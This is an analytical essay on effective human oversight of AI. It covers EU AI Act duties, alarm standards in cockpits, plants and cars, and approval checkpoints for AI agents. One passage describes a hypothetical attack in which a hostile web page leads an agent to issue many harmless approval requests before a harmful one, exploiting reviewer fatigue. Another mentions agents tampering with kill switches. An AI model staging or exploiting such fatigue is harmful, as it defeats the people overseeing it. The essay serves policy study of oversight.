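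According to a review by Saghafian and colleagues, an overseer needs the power to intervene and enough knowledge to understand the system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers both, but it doesn't mention workload or limit how many decisions one person may oversee.

Clause 4(b), which comes closest to addressing fading attention, requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier object that the law could regulate the risk itself instead, and that its focus on providers neglects the design and context that cause the bias. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, which gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

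The stop button in clause 4(e) has a clearer purpose, because it must bring the system to a halt in a *safe* state. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane would arguably fail that test. But the button is useful only if someone knows in time to press it, and Article 14 does not separately require an alert. A provider could argue that monitoring under clause 4(a) implies such a requirement.

The fifth paragraph, the only one that contains a number, covers systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker spots 60 per cent of wrong matches. If their mistakes are independent, 16 per cent of wrong matches get past both. If they overlook the same faces, 40 per cent do, and the second checker adds nothing. Separate checking therefore matters as much as having two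 checkers. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although a wrong match may do great harm there.

### Article 26: what the user must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that following the instructions may create a serious risk. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before introducing a high-risk system at work.

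"Necessary support" could include enough time to check each case. However, the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a company that gives one recruiter 400 applications a day breaks no explicit limit. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. The chart shows who is responsible, but the logs would be better evidence if they recorded how long each review took and what the reviewer changed.

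Adaptive software that times alerts by tracking a supervisor's eyes could itself become high-risk if her employer also used it to assess her, because Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. The Act bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under its recitals, detecting fatigue in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents does not count as inferring emotions.

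### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Under the Act's transitional rules, most systems already in use when the duties begin must comply only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of design changes.

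Nobody has yet had to decide what "effectively" means in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Commission is still preparing guidelines on the requirements, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. While companies wait for European standards, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published interim advice in its *Human oversight guideline*.

Those standards may settle more than the guidelines do, because a provider that follows an officially recognised one is legally presumed to comply. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of the European draft on oversight. It came out on 7 August 2026, and public comment closed on 7 October. It addresses the problems of alerts much more directly than the Act does, with sections on the time available to react, overload, interventions triggered by an alert, cases where a person cannot intervene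 in real time, testing for automation bias, and the independence of the people who check biometric matches.

If the final standard turns these headings into measurable requirements, providers will have to show how a person responds under a heavy workload. However, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British entry for the same draft, describes the standard as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Those organisations can test a screen with a rested recruiter, but only her employer decides how many applications she gets. A draft international guide, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), applies to all kinds of organisation, but it will not be binding by itself.

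### Cockpits: the alert has to work

Older rules in aviation and industry regulate alerts and cover the person's role in less detail, because they were written for systems that already had a crew or an operator.

The US airworthiness rule on flight-crew alerting, 14 CFR 25.1322, applies to airliners and other large aircraft. Alerts must tell the crew what is wrong and help them decide what to do. The crew must be able to detect and understand alerts in all foreseeable operating conditions, including when several occur at once. The rule divides alerts into warnings, which need an immediate response; cautions, which need immediate awareness and a later response; and advisories. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses. This is sensible, since 11 of 28 pilots in the windshear experiment missed an audible alarm.

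The rule also requires designers to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts, which is one justification for holding back minor warnings during take-off. The crew must be able to silence a faulty alert that distracts them, but the control must not be so easy to reach that they operate it by "habitual reflexive action". The cockpit must then show unmistakably that the alert is off. At Guam, the FAA's own ground system gave the controller no such indication. A coding agent's approval prompt does roughly the opposite of what the cockpit rule requires, because the key that dismisses the prompt is the easiest one to press by habit.

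A manufacturer must provide working alerts and convince the regulator that crews can detect and understand them, usually with the help of simulator and flight tests. It doesn't have to show that a particular crew will still respond well in the tenth hour of a night flight.

### Chemical plants: counting the alarms

Process plants have numerical targets. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, appeared in 1999, five years after the Milford Haven explosion. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. Neither is a law, but safety regulators often treat them as a measure of good practice. ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that requires a timely response from the operator, so a signal that needs no response should not be an alarm at all. Its main targets are for each operator's position:

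| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate | About 6 alarms an hour, and 12 at most |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Less than about 1 per cent |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | 5 per cent at most |

Averages alone can hide a dangerous alarm flood. The 11 minutes before the Milford Haven explosion make up about 0.03 per cent of a 30-day month, so a plant could have the same flood and still meet the 1 per cent target. It would badly miss the target for the worst ten minutes, because the two operators shared 25 alarms a minute, or about 125 each in ten minutes. EEMUA 191 classes more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as excessive.

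Hospital alarm rates are unusually high compared with these targets. The San Francisco intensive care monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day. A nurse covering two such beds would get about 16 alarms an hour, which is above the maximum manageable rate for a control room under ISA-18.2.

A plant can meet every target in the table by deleting alarms, including useful ones. ISA-18.2 guards against this by requiring engineers to justify each alarm and record the response it requires. Even so, the targets measure the operator's workload, and a plant could meet them without knowing how often the operator responds correctly.

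### Cars: warnings that depend on the driver

Car rules come closest to requiring adaptive alerts. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The car has to monitor the driver's engagement, warn her if she looks away from the road for more than about five seconds, and give stronger warnings if she doesn't respond.

That alone would hardly have prevented the Tempe crash. The safety driver's last look down began about six seconds before impact, so a warning after five seconds would have sounded about one second before impact, just as she looked up. But it would also have sounded during her 26.5-second look on the previous lap, when it could still have changed her behaviour.

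Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, gives credit for warnings linked to the driver's state, such as a collision warning that becomes more sensitive when a camera detects distraction. The SAVE-IT researchers tested this idea, with mixed results. ISO's *Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) offers car makers high-level guidance on monitoring drivers of partly automated cars.

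Both the UN rule and the Euro NCAP credit use the driver's gaze as a substitute for readiness, and a US recall shows why that may not be enough. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. A software update added more prominent alerts and extra checks, and suspended use of the system for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate and whether drivers responded to it, citing its own early tests and crashes in cars that had received the update.

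### Guidance for AI agents

Guidance for AI agents is newer and largely voluntary. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe Singapore's framework for agentic AI, under which organisations should define checkpoints that require human approval. High stakes, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour by the agent, or a boundary set by the user should trigger a checkpoint. A request made in these cases is far more informative than one made before every command. It is still a static alert, because none of the four triggers depends on the state of the person who answers.

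Bengio and colleagues recognise that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. They report that, in replies to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft wanted agents to refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause approval fatigue on purpose. An attacker who controls a web page might lead an agent to make 50 harmless approval requests before a harmful one. Limiting how many requests one person can receive would therefore improve security as well as protect that person's attention.

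As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues favour *graduated autonomy*, in which an agent with a reliable record needs fewer approvals. But if tired reviewers approved everything, the agent's record will look good whether or not it was safe. An organisation should base the decision to reduce approvals on what happened afterwards, such as deleted files or reversed changes, and on tests with known answers. Greater autonomy also leaves the reviewer watching a more reliable system, and people check reliable systems least.

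Some existing products adjust what an agent can do based on whether anyone is watching. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, has a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. This resembles the driver-monitoring rule, which also depends on whether the person is present.

Other guidance concerns the ability to stop an AI system. China's AI safety framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems, and a Singapore case study recommends placing the kill switch where the agent cannot tamper with it. These measures make sure the switch works but don't help anyone decide when to use it, which may be the harder part when there are many agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than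 humans can intervene" as a possible failure.

### Should the law require human approval?

Requiring a named person to approve each important decision has several advantages. It makes one person responsible, so a rejected applicant can find out who made the decision and ask for reasons. An inspector can quickly check the logs for compliance without first defining good oversight. The rule can also take effect before anyone has data on how often the system fails. And for some decisions, especially the use of lethal force, many people want a human to answer for the outcome even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

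The log looks the same however carefully the person reads. In Anthropic's swapped-command test, people approved most of the dangerous commands, and each approval would have satisfied a rule that required only approval. A regulator who accepts the log certifies a check that may have stopped working, and the company may then see less need for other safeguards. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one interviewee complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

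Assigning responsibility can also be unfair. A recruiter who must clear 400 applications in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. If she approves a wrongful rejection, her name is in the log, although only her employer could have given her more time.

These objections are strong against treating a person's approval as proof of oversight, but weaker against requiring approval at all. A law could keep the named person and also require the company to show that she catches failures. The AI Act's wording allows this, since a regulator could reasonably decide that someone who misses most of a system's serious errors does not "effectively" oversee it.

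### What a performance-based rule would require

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, while a test would measure the share of failures that the person and system together handle in time.

Suppose the law required companies to ensure that 90 per cent of failures are handled in time. If the detector catches 95 per cent of failures and the supervisor spots half of the rest unaided, the supervisor would have to act in time on at least 92 per cent of the failures that trigger an alert. A company that fell short could improve the detector, reduce the supervisor's workload or install a safe fallback, so the regulator wouldn't have to choose between static and adaptive alerts.

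Real failures are too rare to measure this quickly, so the company would have to seed the work with canaries, such as Anthropic's swapped command. A reviewer who catches only 90 per cent of failures has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row, so a run of 29 would be good evidence that a reviewer catches more than 90 per cent. But a reviewer who catches 95 per cent would complete such a run only 23 per cent of the time, so the rule would fail most good reviewers. A fair test needs more cases and must allow some misses, which is easier to arrange for a team than for one person.

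Seeding can also make supervisors look better at detecting danger than they are. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the company adds one test for every 50 requests, dangerous-looking requests become about 20 times as common, and people detect frequent signals better than rare ones. Testing mostly in quiet hours can also inflate the score. A supervisor who catches 95 per cent of tests in quiet hours and 40 per cent during alert floods would average 89.5 per cent if nine-tenths of the tests came in quiet hours. A regulator should ask for the results from the busiest hours separately.

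A second part of the rule would limit the load by capping the requests per reviewer or the length of a session. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* raises maximum durations for oversight tasks as a possible requirement. The right cap depends on the work. If a proper review takes three minutes, a reviewer can handle at most 20 requests an hour. The law would also have to specify whether requests over the cap wait, go to a colleague or trigger a safe fallback. Otherwise, the company can meet the cap by raising the threshold for review and letting more actions through unreviewed. The company should therefore report failures among the actions it never sent to a reviewer, alongside the number of requests. Yan's experiment is another reason not to rely on a cap alone, because people who received fewer requests did not check them more carefully.

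Regulators would also need access to the results. The seven companies in the Markey inquiry would not disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Supervisors would need some protection too, because if a company dismisses anyone who fails a seeded test, its staff will learn to watch for tests instead of real failures.

Measurement works best where people agree on what counts as a failure, such as a broken rotor or a deleted database. In hiring there is often no agreed right answer, which is partly why Laux and Ruschemeier expect the Act's duty on automation bias to be hard to enforce. A company could still plant obvious errors, such as an invented applicant whose degree the software has misread, but a recruiter who catches all of them may be missing subtler biases in the software.
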